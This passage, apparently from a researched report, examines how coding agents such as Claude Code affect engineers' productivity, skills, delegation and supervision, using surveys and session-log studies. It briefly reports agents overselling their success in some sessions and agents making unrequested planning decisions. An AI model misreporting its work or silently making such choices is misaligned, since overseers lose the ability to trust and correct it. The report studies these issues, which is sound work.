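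Other engineers were not worried. One said that AI still made them think problems through, and that testing ideas faster had sped up their learning. Another said they had lost only less important skills, such as making charts, and could still write critical code very well. A third rejected the idea of getting rusty, saying it made sense only if coding would one day go back to how it was before Claude 3.5, a model from 2024.

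If coding never returns to how it was done before AI, engineers may not need to write much code by hand again. But the concern about oversight would remain, because it applies most strongly when AI writes nearly everything and people only check it.

Anthropic did not report how many engineers held each of these views, so the interviews show only the range of opinion. They are also weak evidence about engineers' skills, because engineers who have become worse at finding errors may not know it. The worried engineers could also be wrong about what matters, since a person can forget a tool's settings and still review code well.

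How much engineers keep writing code by hand may depend partly on whether they enjoy it. One engineer, who had been programming for 25 years, felt that an era was ending and got much of their professional satisfaction from being good at programming. Another had thought they loved writing code, but found that they mainly loved what the code let them do. Engineers like the second have little reason to write code by hand except to stay in practice.

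### Fewer questions for colleagues

Many questions that engineers used to ask one another now went to Claude first. One employee was asking far more questions than before, but 80–90% of them went to Claude. Another relied on their team 80% less, but considered the remaining 20% crucial and still talked to people about it. About half of those interviewed said collaboration in their team hadn't changed.

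The people who noticed a change had mixed feelings. Some were glad not to take up a colleague's time, while others disliked hearing "have you asked Claude?" when they wanted to talk to a person. A senior engineer was sad that junior colleagues came to them less often, but thought the juniors got better answers and learned faster. In Anthropic's 2026 article *When AI builds itself*, another employee said that small favors, such as helping someone get a script to run, had kept people aware of each other. Asking Claude was faster and left nobody owing a favor, but the employee called each request "a lost bid for human collaboration".

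Such exchanges can also help with supervision. A colleague who hears a question may point out that it is the wrong one, or learn about a change that will affect their own work. Claude can do some of this, but it lacks information that nobody has written down. But engineers have not withdrawn from one another altogether. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that by the fall of 2026, technical employees at Anthropic who didn't manage anyone spent 16% more time in meetings than a year earlier. Part of the increase in meetings across the company came from its growth.

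### What has changed since August 2025

The most capable models available to these engineers were Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, and much better ones have come out since. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees on its research teams about Claude Mythos Preview. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much as they would have without AI. In the August 2025 survey, the average was one and a half times. The 2026 question covered only projects they would have worked on anyway, which should keep extra work from inflating the answers, but Anthropic still expects that the true gain was somewhat smaller.

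A staff poll from August 2026 is consistent with this. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) report that 59% of Anthropic's staff said a task well suited to AI took them a quarter of the time or less. More than half thought that by 2030 AI could handle 80% or more of the work they were doing. The 1,334 respondents came from every department, not only engineering, according to a Korean summary of the study, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026).

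Some of the engineers' rules for what to delegate have probably become outdated faster than others. Engineers kept some tasks because Claude was not good enough at them, and better models weaken that reason. They kept others because explaining the task or checking the result took too long. Models that can look up a team's documents and past decisions reduce the time needed to explain, but an engineer who wants to understand a change still has to read it. One engineer interviewed in 2025 expected that learning to review AI's work meaningfully would take longer in future and require more specialization.

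The views on skill may now be the most outdated. In 2025, engineers who felt confident about their skills often pointed to the hard or critical code they still wrote themselves. By May 2026, one Anthropic employee had not written any code for about five months.

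## What larger surveys say about speed, value and additional work

Anthropic's engineers reported in 2025 that they got 50% more done with Claude, but the survey didn't measure whether the additional work was as valuable as the rest. METR asked about value directly when it surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI. Median estimates of the value produced were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times as much as without AI, depending on how the question was worded.

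### METR's survey of technical workers

Only a quarter of the respondents (87 people) were software engineers. Academics and PhD students were the largest group, with 129 people, followed by 71 researchers and 48 founders and managers. METR told respondents to think of value as whatever they, their team or their leadership would find valuable.

METR asked about value in several ways because people found different wordings natural. It asked respondents how many months they would have needed, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's, and how many copies of them, all working without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them. It also asked about value as a fraction, so someone who would have needed two months should have answered about a half. Answers to the months and fraction questions differed more than METR expected, so many respondents probably had no firm figure in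 mind.

The median respondent estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and 2 times as valuable in March 2026, and expected the figure to reach 2.5 in March 2027. The 2025 estimate relies on memory, but an increase is plausible because the average respondent had used coding agents for only seven months.

METR's sample is not representative. METR found people through GitHub, academic directories, social media and its own staff's contacts, and only about 2% of those it emailed took part. Half the respondents regularly used Claude Code. People who use AI more reported larger gains in value, so a representative sample of engineers might have given lower figures.

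METR has other reasons to think the survey answers are too high. In its early 2025 trial, developers greatly overestimated how much time AI saved them. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR tentatively thinks this is because its staff knew about the trial and corrected for it, although they may have corrected too much or do different work.

METR also examined seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could see published work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Two others described results that did not fit what METR knew about agents. One seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, though METR thought this was better described as a gain in speed or quantity than in value. The last two gave too little detail to judge. Seven extreme answers barely affect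 a median, but they show that people can sincerely misjudge their gains by a wide margin.

The median respondent also said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep their AI tools for that month. This is consistent with a large gain in value, but the two are only loosely related because an employee's output mostly benefits the employer. An employee might pay little for a tool that doubles their output.

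### Why AI can raise speed more than value

Suppose a data dashboard would take an engineer ten hours to build by hand but takes one hour with AI, and she builds it only once she has AI. The dashboard must be worth at least one hour of her other work, or she would not build it now, and less than ten hours, or she would have built it before. After subtracting the hour she spends on it, she gains between zero and nine hours' worth of work.

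The nine hours AI seems to save her are therefore an upper limit, which she approaches only if she had nearly decided to build the dashboard by hand.

The same reasoning applies to several tasks. In the invented example below, the engineer has ideas for six dashboards, each of which takes ten hours by hand or one hour with AI. Each dashboard's value is given in hours of her other work.

| Dashboard | Worth | Built by hand? | Built with AI? | Gain from AI |
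|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 hours | Yes | Yes | 9 hours |
| B | 8 hours | No | Yes | 7 hours |
| C | 6 hours | No | Yes | 5 hours |
| D | 4 hours | No | Yes | 3 hours |
| E | 2 hours | No | Yes | 1 hour |
| F | Half an hour | No | No | None |

AI gains her 25 hours' worth of work. Someone who counted only the dashboard she would have built anyway would put the gain at 9 hours, and someone who credited AI with nine hours for each of the five would get 45. In a mathematical note, METR shows that the true gain lies between these two figures:

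hours saved per task × tasks done before AI ≤ gain ≤ hours saved per task × tasks done with AI

Calculating the exact gain would require knowing how many dashboards she would build if each took eight hours, six hours, and so on. Economists call this relationship a demand curve, and the gain is the area under it between the old and new times per dashboard. Cunningham (2025) warns that shortcuts that avoid tracing the whole curve become riskier as the time savings grow.

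These limits depend on the engineer choosing her own tasks and correctly judging how long they will take and what they are worth. If her manager insists on a dashboard, or she builds one because working with agents is fun, it may be worth less than the hour she spends on it. She might also spend the hour mainly to learn how to use the AI.

She also has to count the time it takes to check the dashboard and keep it working. Checking can take up much of that time. The blogger Dubach reports that in Stack Overflow's 2025 developer survey, 46% of respondents did not trust the output of AI tools, and 66% named code that was almost right as their top frustration.

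Finally, the calculation in hours assumes that she can work extra hours, and that an extra hour is the same sacrifice before and after AI. If her week is fixed at 40 hours, she has to drop another task for every new one. With AI, she could have fixed two bugs in the hour she gives up, rather than one by hand, so an hour is worth more than it was before AI.

METR (2026) instead compares ratios for a fixed working day. In its example, an engineer spends four hours writing four documents and four hours making four code changes. AI then halves the time for a code change but doesn't help with documents. She still divides her day equally, so she writes four documents and makes eight code changes.

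With AI, her old day's work would take six hours instead of eight, a speed gain of 33%. Her new day's work would have taken twelve hours by hand, a speed gain of 50%. METR supposes that the value of her day is the square root of documents times code changes, so each extra code change adds less value unless she also writes more documents. The value of her day then rises by 41%, which is between the two speed gains.

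| Time for one code change | Speed gain on old tasks | Value gain | Speed gain on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls from 1 hour to half an hour | 33% | 41% | 50% |
| Falls from 5 hours to 1 hour | 67% | 124% | 200% |

The gap between speed and value grows as AI gets faster at some tasks. METR gives the example of an academic who spends four hours of a 40-hour week building a small website with AI, which would have taken 30 times as long by hand, and the rest on work that AI doesn't speed up. Without AI, the same work would have taken 156 hours, so the academic works 3.9 times as fast. But if the website is worth only the four hours it took, the week's work is no more valuable than before.

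METR calls tasks like this "Cadillac tasks", meaning tasks of limited value that people do only because AI has made them quick. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, gives examples from METR, such as building a tool that draws how a project's tasks depend on one another, or redoing a project's entire statistical method for one sanity check. These tasks still have some value. Kwa estimates that AI speeds up most people's work on them by a factor of less than 25. If people choose these tasks over core code that they could write by hand, an hour spent on them with AI must be worth at least as much as an hour spent on that code. Each hour of hand work that AI replaces must therefore be worth at least a twenty-fifth as much.

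There is some direct evidence that engineers change what they work on. METR (2026) reports that some developers in a later METR trial said they attempted different kinds of tasks now that they had agents, favoring what AI does well. METR had expected speed and value to differ even more than they did in its 2026 survey. Respondents may have changed their work less than METR supposed. They may also have thought partly about speed when they answered the questions on value, in which case even the range of 1.4 to 2 times is too high.

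### Anthropic's poll of its research staff

In Anthropic's March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was about four times as much output, which is higher than any of the value gains in METR's survey. Anthropic asked only about projects people would have worked on anyway, but people can also add new tasks within those projects. A researcher who would once have run three analyses for a paper might now run twenty, and the last few may add very little. The reported gain may therefore still be closer to a gain in speed than in value.

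In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a document on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic estimates that its research was progressing less than twice as fast overall, not four times as fast, and notes that the answers varied widely. Researchers also need computing power to test promising ideas at scale, which AI assistance does not supply.

Early impressions inside Anthropic were also too favorable. In the first weeks of internal use, staff claimed several times that Mythos Preview had independently made a major research contribution. Anthropic followed up on each claim and found that the contribution was real but smaller than it had first seemed, or of a different kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified.

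People's answers can also change when they are asked to clarify them. Anthropic asked 18 employees about the model's strengths and limits, and one said it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Four others gave it a 50% chance of being able to after three months of work on the tools around it. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the question with respondents, as they had for the previous model. METR (2026), reviewing Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, was similarly unconvinced by a staff survey on model use because of its small sample and how it framed the questions.

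Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an essay from an AI safety organization, shows how much a productivity figure depends on its definition. One definition is the speed-up that would be as valuable to Anthropic as its AI if employees did everything faster without AI, including meetings and thinking. The essay calls a fourfold gain in this sense very unlikely and estimates, with low confidence, a speed-up of about 1.55x. Last week's work might still have taken four times as long without AI, since it included tasks that people chose because AI was good at them.

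Kwa estimates the gain from the amount of code instead of from people's opinions. Anthropic's engineers were merging about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before they had AI agents. Kwa uses a standard economic formula in which more code is worth less if nothing else increases:

gain in research output = (gain in code) ^ (share of time spent on code before AI)

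If researchers used to spend half their time on code, the gain is the square root of eight, or about 2.8. Kwa lowers this to around 2.5, mainly because AI probably speeds up low-stakes code more than high-stakes code. If AI also writes nearly twice as many lines to do the same job, the gain is about 2. But the formula assumes that AI helps only with code, so the true gain could be higher. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

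Neither Kwa nor Redwood Research measured value directly, and their estimates differ widely. But both estimates are well below four, so the poll is weak evidence that AI had made Anthropic's researchers four times as valuable.

### What the additional work at Anthropic was worth

Anthropic's 2025 survey implied that about 16% of its engineers' total work was additional (27% of 59%). Both of those averages could be off by up to ten percentage points, so the true share could be from about 8% to 26%.

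Even if the 16% figure is accurate, it does not mean that engineers produced 16% more value. If it refers to time, it comes to 6.4 hours of a 40-hour week. Engineers chose to spend those hours on additional work, so that work was presumably worth at least as much as anything else they could have done. If it would have taken ten times as long by hand, it was worth at most 64 hours of their time, since they would not have done it without AI. The gain was then between zero and about 58 hours' worth. A survey could narrow this range by asking engineers the longest they would have been willing to spend on each task.

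Small fixes show how the upper limit can fail. They made up 8.6% of the Claude Code tasks in Anthropic's sample and ranged from shortcuts for typing commands to tools for displaying a program's performance. This is a share of tasks, so it doesn't measure how long the fixes took or how much they were worth. Engineers had usually put these fixes off but would have made some of them eventually, so part of the gain from those is having them sooner.

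But a fix that nobody bothered to make can still save more time than it takes to make by hand. Imagine a shortcut that takes one engineer a day to write and saves each of 100 colleagues a minute a day. In about a week, it would save as much time as it took to write. She may still never write it, because she would save only a minute a day herself. If AI cuts the work to half an hour, she might do it as a favor, and the company would gain far more time than AI saved her.

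In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one class of API errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer who oversaw the work estimated that it would have taken a person four years, which is a little over one working day per fix. Anthropic presents this as additional work that would not have happened otherwise.

Four years is an estimate of how long the fixes would have taken an engineer by hand. If Anthropic had thought they were worth that much time, it could have assigned someone to make them. But it may never have considered the question, in which case the fact that nobody made them is weak evidence about their value. That value depends on how many errors customers were getting and how much trouble each one caused. A thousandfold reduction matters far more if customers were getting a million errors a day than if they were getting a thousand.

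Even as a measure of the effort required, the estimate may also be too high. Anthropic explains that fixing other people's bugs is slow because one person struggles to keep so much unfamiliar code in mind. Engineers who had written the code might have fixed each bug faster. The work with AI also required computing power and whatever time the overseeing engineer and any reviewers spent on more than 800 changes.

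### What Claude users expect from AI

The Economic Index Survey, which Anthropic launched in April 2026, has a much larger sample and lets the company compare people's answers with how they use Claude. Anthropic matched the answers of about 9,700 Claude users to their session logs from mid-May to early June. It drew up to 20 sessions per person and left out anyone with fewer than five, so the sample consists of fairly regular users. Only about 30% of them worked in computing or mathematical jobs, and another 23% were managers.

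Nearly six in ten respondents expected AI to be able to do a larger share of their tasks on its own within a year, and over a third thought it could do most or nearly all of them by then.

When asked what AI would never be able to do, respondents most often cited judgment and understanding the situation. People with at least 15 years of experience put the share of their work that AI could already do about ten percentage points lower than people in their first year did. Experienced people may have harder jobs. They may also notice faults in AI's work that beginners miss, and if so, beginners could be handing over tasks they can't yet check.

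People with a higher automation share (the share of their sessions in which Claude did the task with little input) also thought AI could do more of their work. They may have learned this by handing over whole tasks and seeing the results or, just as possibly, handed over whole tasks because they already trusted AI.

Anthropic asked respondents how AI would affect their pay, job security, chances of finding a new job, sense of meaning, autonomy and contact with other people over the coming year. Those who delegated more to AI, as measured by automation share, were more optimistic on all six, especially about pay and finding a job. Respondents in general, however, worried more about junior colleagues' jobs than about their own.

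One explanation is that enthusiasts both delegate more and expect more. Anthropic tested this by controlling for how long each person had used Claude.ai, and the results barely changed. But early users are not necessarily enthusiasts, so the test only partly addresses this explanation. Delegating more may also bring larger benefits, which would give people good reason to be optimistic.

### Reported learning and actual skill

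Sixty-eight percent of respondents said they learned more with AI, and 57% said AI had made their skills more valuable. Respondents with a higher automation share were more likely to say their skills had become more valuable. However, those who mostly handed tasks to Claude were about as likely to report learning more as those who mostly worked alongside it.

This counts somewhat against the idea that delegation stops people from learning. Some of the engineers Anthropic interviewed in 2025 had noticed that they were picking up less knowledge as they worked. If this were much more common among heavy delegators, fewer of them would probably say they learned more.

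However, a person can learn more and lose a skill at the same time. Suppose an engineer learns a lot about mobile apps by building her first one with Claude, but stops debugging server code by hand and gets worse at it. She can truthfully say that she is learning more with AI, but her answer would not show whether she could still find a subtle fault on the server. If she has not tried lately, she may not know either. Anthropic acknowledges that the data do not rule out skill erosion, and notes that a skill can fade even as it becomes more valuable.

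The comparison is also between different people at one point in time. If quick learners are more willing to delegate, they might report as much learning as everyone else even if delegation had slowed their learning. The logs cover only a few weeks, so somebody who began delegating heavily in May looks the same as somebody who has done so for a year and has had far longer to get out of practice.

The question also covers skills other than those an engineer needs to check code. A marketing manager who has learned to write a simple database query counts as learning more, and so does an engineer who has learned to give an agent clearer instructions but no longer reads what it writes.

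## What session logs show about who decides

Session logs record what a person typed and what the agent did next, which is useful because people can misjudge their own work. In June 2026, Anthropic used such logs to study who makes decisions when people work with Claude Code. The study covered about 400,000 sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Software workers were the largest group, but the sample also included managers, scientists, designers and lawyers. To protect users' privacy, Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the transcripts and answered questions about each one, and the researchers saw only totals for groups of users.

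### How a model sorts the decisions

For each session, the model lists the meaningful decisions, sorts them into planning and execution, and attributes each one to the person or to Claude. This gives the person's share of the planning decisions and their share of the execution decisions in each session.

Suppose an engineer asks for a button that exports invoices as PDFs. She tells Claude to reuse the template from the company's reports, and says the work is done when the tests pass. The model might produce a list like this invented one:

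| Decision | Kind | Who made it |
|---|---|---|
| Build an export button | Planning | Engineer |
| Export PDFs, not spreadsheets | Planning | Engineer |
| Stop when the tests pass | Planning | Engineer |
| Leave out cancelled invoices | Planning | Claude |
| Reuse the report template | Execution | Engineer |
| Which files to change | Execution | Claude |
| How to write the code | Execution | Claude |
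| Which tests to add | Execution | Claude |
| Which commands to run | Execution | Claude |

The engineer made three of the four planning decisions (75%) and one of the five execution decisions (20%), close to the real averages of about 70% and 20%. Anthropic sums this up as people deciding what to build and the agent deciding how to build it.

Measuring Claude's share of decisions counts each one equally, though some matter much more than others. For example, if Claude leaves out cancelled invoices, it could cause trouble for the accountants, and the engineer may not know that Claude made that choice. If Claude makes 30% of the planning decisions, part of supervising it is finding the ones that nobody discussed.

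Some decisions are also hard to assign. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that when Claude Code stops to consult the user, it most often does so to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops). If the user picks the approach Claude recommends, both had a part in the decision. A user may also paste in a plan that a colleague or another AI wrote, which would look like her own in the transcript.

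The averages cover only interactive sessions. Anthropic left out "headless" use, in which somebody runs a single prompt without a conversation, as well as sessions in other companies' code editors and in software built on its developer kits. Much of the excluded use is automatic, such as a program that sends every new bug report to Claude. The excluded use makes up a substantial share of activity, so Claude probably makes a larger share of decisions across all use of Claude Code than the study's figures show.

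### How closely people watch

In a typical session, the user wrote about four prompts and Claude took about ten actions per prompt on average, such as reading a file or running a command, for a total of around 40 actions. Anthropic notes that Claude averaged more than 100 actions per prompt in about 2% of sessions. Claude did more between prompts when it also did the planning. Anthropic counted about 16 actions per prompt where Claude made over 80% of the planning decisions, and about eight where the user made over 80% of the execution decisions.

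In its February 2026 report on autonomy, Anthropic measured how long Claude Code works in each turn before it stops. The median was about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. The longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then became somewhat shorter as many new users arrived. The growth was steady, without jumps when new models came out, which Anthropic takes as a sign that people could have given the existing models more freedom than they did. Running time is a rough measure of autonomy, though, because a faster model finishes the same work sooner.

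By default, Claude Code asks for permission before each action, but users can let it approve everything automatically. People with fewer than 50 past sessions did this in about 20% of sessions, and people with 750 did it in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times. Anthropic thinks experienced users had moved from approving every step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong.

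That may be right, but interruptions would probably rise even if people watched no more closely. People who approve each action can stop Claude by refusing, but once they turn on automatic approval, they have to interrupt. Experienced users may also bring harder tasks. And many interruptions have little to do with catching errors. Users supplied missing technical context or corrections in only 32% of them, while 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

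Automatic approval removes the stream of requests that, according to Mitchell and colleagues, wears down people's attention. An engineer can still review the code before merging it, but she has to decide for herself when to look.

People seem to be less involved in harder tasks. Anthropic studied actions that businesses' software took through the API and found some human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Both figures are upper limits, because the model that graded the actions sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. Approving each step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds of them, but long tasks also give an agent more chances to make mistakes while nobody is watching.

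An agent that asked for help whenever it was unsure would make the supervisor's job easier. Anthropic reported that on complex tasks, Claude Code asks for clarification more often than people interrupt it, and that it asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. *SWE-chat*, by Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues at Stanford (2026), collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to make their logs public. In those sessions, Claude Code asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted it (4.5%).

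Those users corrected Claude, rejected its work or reported a failure after another 46% of prompts. The rate was about the same in sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the code. This is good evidence that people who leave the writing to an agent still look at what it does, at least among developers willing to publish their logs. The rate doesn't measure how many errors they missed, because people push back only on errors they notice.

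### Delegation in chat and in Claude Code

The longest series of data on delegation comes from the Economic Index, which classifies conversations on Claude.ai. The January 2026 *Anthropic Economic Index report* allows this comparison:

| Claude.ai conversations | Automation | Directive (part of automation) | Augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 41% | 27% | 56% |
| August 2025 | 49% | 39% | 47% |
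| November 2025 | 45% | 32% | 52% |

In August 2025, people seemed to be moving quickly toward handing whole tasks to Claude, but about half of that change had reversed by November. Anthropic suggests that new features, such as creating files and remembering earlier conversations, led people to collaborate with Claude more. The share of this collaborative use, called augmentation, rose slightly again in February 2026.

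The data also suggest that engineers were moving their coding away from Claude.ai. Computer and mathematical tasks fell from 40% of Claude.ai conversations in March 2025 to 34% in November. The March 2026 *Anthropic Economic Index report* describes coding as moving from Claude.ai to the API data, where Claude Code had become a large part of the traffic. Automation fell sharply in the API data at the same time, but this may not mean that businesses delegated less, because Claude Code splits its work into many small requests, which Anthropic labels as separate tasks.

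In April 2025, Anthropic classed 49% of coding conversations on Claude.ai as automation, compared with 79% of those in Claude Code. But people might have used the two products for different work.

In its June 2026 Index report, Anthropic separated these explanations. A model rated how much Claude decided by itself in each conversation, from 1 to 5. The average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. About two thirds of the gap arose because people delegated the same kinds of work more fully in Claude Code, and the rest because they used it for different things. The gap was 0.53 points for scripts and short pieces of code. The contrast was clearest for blog posts, because the requests were similar in both places. The median conversation that produced a blog post took 13 rounds in chat or Cowork, but a single prompt in Claude Code.

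Better models account for only part of this gap. Claude Code sessions used Opus, the most capable class of model in the comparison, far more often, but a gap of 0.26 points remained among conversations that used the mid-range Sonnet. Working with an agent may lead people to hand over more. They may also open Claude Code when they have already decided to hand something over, and there is no way to separate these two explanations using the logs.

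Experience seems to lead people to delegate less on Claude.ai and more in Claude Code. The March 2026 *Anthropic Economic Index report* found that on Claude.ai, people who had signed up at least six months earlier went back and forth with Claude more and gave it fewer whole tasks than newer users did. In Claude Code, experienced users approved more actions automatically. An engineer could do both by thinking a design through in chat and then giving an agent the code to write. But the data leave out people who gave up on Claude, so the long-standing users may always have worked differently from the newcomers.

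### The fall in debugging sessions

The model also sorted each Claude Code session by its main purpose. Between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. The share spent running and deploying software rose from 14% to 21%, and the combined share for writing and data analysis rose from about 10% to 20%. Anthropic estimated what each session's work would cost on a freelance marketplace, and this value rose by 27% on average.

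The fall in debugging could mean that Claude makes fewer mistakes, or that it fixes its own mistakes before anyone has to ask. A session counts as building something even if Claude spends half of it debugging. Debugging's share may also have fallen because other kinds of sessions grew faster. If the number of debugging sessions had stayed the same, other sessions would only have had to slightly more than double to produce this fall, and the number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February 2026 alone.

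These explanations have different consequences for skill. If Claude fixes its own mistakes without engineers seeing them, engineers get less practice at debugging. But if the change comes from new users without a technical background who write reports with Claude Code, engineers may be debugging as much as ever.

### Expertise and success

The study also offers evidence on whether a person needs skill to direct an agent. The model rated each user's expertise on a five-point scale from novice to expert, based on how precisely the user gave directions, what she asked Claude to verify, and whether she tended to correct Claude or Claude tended to correct her. The rating applies to the task at hand. In one of Anthropic's examples, an accountant who has never used Python but knows exactly which rules a script must follow counts as an expert. A senior engineer asking a first question about Rust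 counts as a beginner.

The model also judged whether the person had achieved their goal. A "verified success" requires both a judgment that they had and at least one firm sign of it, such as passing tests, a saved code change that matches the request, or the user saying it worked. A session "hits trouble" when there is firm evidence of a problem, such as an error, a failed test or a frustrated user.

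| Outcome | Novices | More expert users |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success, all sessions | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
| At least partial success, all sessions | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate and above) |
| Verified success after trouble | 4% | 15% (experts) |
| At least partial success after trouble | 60% | 80–81% (intermediate and above) |
| Failed after trouble with no code written | 19% | 5–7% (everyone else) |

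These figures compare sessions matched on kind of work, subject, month, estimated value and whether the person had a software job. Most of the improvement comes between novice and intermediate, and experts do only a little better than intermediates.

Claude also did more per prompt for experts, taking about 12 actions compared with five for novices. Much of that difference reflects what they were working on. After Anthropic controlled for the kind and value of the work, the user's occupation and the model, each step up the expertise scale was associated with 9% more actions. Over the four steps from novice to expert, that is about 41% more, compared with 140% before those adjustments.

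The results for sessions in trouble are harder to interpret. Anthropic points out that experts run into trouble less often and probably on harder problems, since the estimated value of a troubled session roughly doubles from the lowest level of expertise to the highest. Harder problems should make recovery less likely, so experts' advantage may be larger than it looks. On the other hand, novices who get stuck on routine problems may be less capable than most novices, which would make the experts' advantage look larger than it is.

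A more serious weakness is that the model inferred both expertise and success from the same transcript. A user who tells Claude to run the tests looks more expert, and passing tests also count as evidence of success. A user may also look like a novice because the session is failing. The method therefore produces some of the gap between 15% and 33%, but nobody knows how much. A better study would measure expertise before the session, perhaps with a short test, and judge success by how the software later performed.

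### Domain knowledge and coding skill

Occupation made less difference than expertise. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else. Rates of at least partial success were almost equal, at 89% and 88%. Each of the ten largest occupational groups came within seven percentage points of the software workers. Managers did slightly better than the software workers, but that may only be because managers are more likely to tell Claude that something worked. Anthropic concludes that steering Claude depends more on knowing a subject well than on being able to write code.

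This counts against one premise of the paradox of supervision, that people need to be able to do the work themselves to catch errors in it. If accountants can direct an agent to write accounting software almost as well as engineers can, it may not matter much that engineers are getting worse at writing code.

But a session can count as a success even when the user misses an error. In the experiment by Ron and colleagues, all 21 faulty interceptor programs had passed their tests, so each could have counted as a verified success. If an accountant and an engineer both accept code with a hidden fault, their sessions look equally successful, even if only the engineer could have found the fault by reading the code.

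The two groups also do different work. A lawyer might build a script that flags missing clauses in contracts, while an engineer changes a payment system that millions of people use. The occupational figures appear to be plain shares, without the adjustments Anthropic made for expertise, so engineers may have reached 34% on harder tasks. Occupation is also only a rough guide to coding skill, since a physicist who has programmed for twenty years would count as a non-coder. The model had to guess occupation from clues such as file names, and could do so in only about 70% of sessions.

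For many tasks, the subject a person has to know is code. Anthropic's example of an expert request came from someone who knew the codebase and its technical environment in depth. In a session about a slow database, an expert's advantage presumably includes a good deal of coding skill.

The results therefore support a narrower claim, that somebody who knows what a program should do can often get an agent to write one that appears to work. Knowing this is also enough to catch some errors, such as the swapped fuel reserves in Zietsman's experiment. But verified success provides almost no evidence about whether the same person would notice a security hole.

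The small gap in success rates between intermediates and experts is also ambiguous. An engineer whose skills slipped from expert to intermediate would see little change in her success rate. This could be because the lost skill no longer mattered, or because it mattered mainly for errors that do not show up before a session ends.

### Checking the grades against what happened to the code

Anthropic checked its model's answers against automatic records, which showed that code had changed in more than 90% of the sessions the model classed as writing or modifying code. It also had a stronger model answer the same questions, and the two models agreed on most sessions. This agreement is weak evidence that the answers are correct, because models often share mistakes. Anthropic thinks the sessions may be too long and complex for human ratings to serve as a standard.

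Baumann and colleagues used a model to score sessions for success on a scale from 0 to 100, and its scores averaged 73. Human raters scored 100 of the sessions, with an average of 78. The similar averages suggest that the model did not score sessions much higher than people did, though they can hide disagreement about particular sessions. Both the model and the raters judged the conversation, in which an agent can describe its work too favorably. Baumann and colleagues cite an analysis by the research organization Transluce, which found that agents oversold their success in 1.8% of these sessions.

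Anthropic could not see whether anyone used the code after a session. The Stanford data include this because a logging tool linked each session to the developer's commits, the changes saved in a project's history. About 59% of the code that agents produced ended up in a commit. Developers chose to discard most of the rest, so a session can succeed even when much of the agent's code goes unused.

Baumann and colleagues call it "vibe coding" when an agent writes at least 99% of the committed code. Vibe coding made up 41% of all sessions, and its share rose from under 20% in February 2026 to over 50% in recent months. In another 25% of sessions, the person wrote all the committed code and used the agent for tasks such as explaining code or finding bugs. Those developers were still practicing writing code, the skill expected to fade under the paradox of supervision.

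Vibe coders kept 65% of the agent's code, compared with 56% for people who shared the writing with the agent. Baumann and colleagues note that the agent may have served vibe coders better, or that vibe coders may have checked its code less. A scan for known security weaknesses somewhat supports the second explanation. Vibe-coded commits introduced 0.47 weaknesses per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 for shared work and 0.12 for commits that people wrote alone.

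These rates may overstate the difference. The rate for all commits was 0.13, so vibe-coded commits must have contributed only a few percent of the lines, and some human commits must have been very large. If those large commits contained copied or generated files with little for a scanner to find, they would make human code look safer than it is. People may also choose vibe coding for prototypes, where they care less about security. But the scanner found these weaknesses in committed code, so neither the agent nor the person supervising it had removed them before the commit.

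## What records from inside AI companies show

Session logs stop at the end of a conversation, but AI companies also record how much code their engineers merge, how long their agents run and how often a person steps in. Anthropic and OpenAI have published some of these figures, though outsiders cannot check most of them.

### Anthropic's internal transcripts

For its 2025 study of its own engineers, Anthropic analyzed 200,000 transcripts of staff using Claude Code in February and August of that year.

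| Average or share of transcripts | February 2025 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Longest run of actions without human input | 9.8 | 21.2 |
| Messages from the person | 6.2 | 4.1 |
| Complexity of the task, from 1 to 5 | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| Building new features | 14.3% | 36.9% |
| Designing or planning code | 1.0% | 9.9% |

People steered Claude less often, and the tasks were somewhat harder. Their complexity rose from the level of fixing an import error in February to that of building a caching system in August. Like other session logs, the transcripts don't show whether engineers also checked Claude's work less. Claude Code had only just come out in February, so some of the change may be due to people getting used to it.

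Anthropic's sampling method shows how the mix of work changed, but not how much work there was. The share of one kind of work, such as debugging sessions in the later logs, can fall simply because other kinds grew faster.

Even so, the number of feature sessions very probably rose. Their share grew by a factor of 2.6, so the number could have fallen only if total use of Claude Code had dropped by more than 61%, which is very unlikely for a tool that was spreading through the company. But engineers may have built many of those features by hand before, so more feature sessions don't necessarily mean that they built more features.

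Anthropic also says that merged changes per engineer per day rose by 67% when its engineering organization adopted Claude Code. This roughly fits the 50% productivity gain that engineers reported, though they may also have started splitting their work into smaller changes.

### Eight times as much merged code

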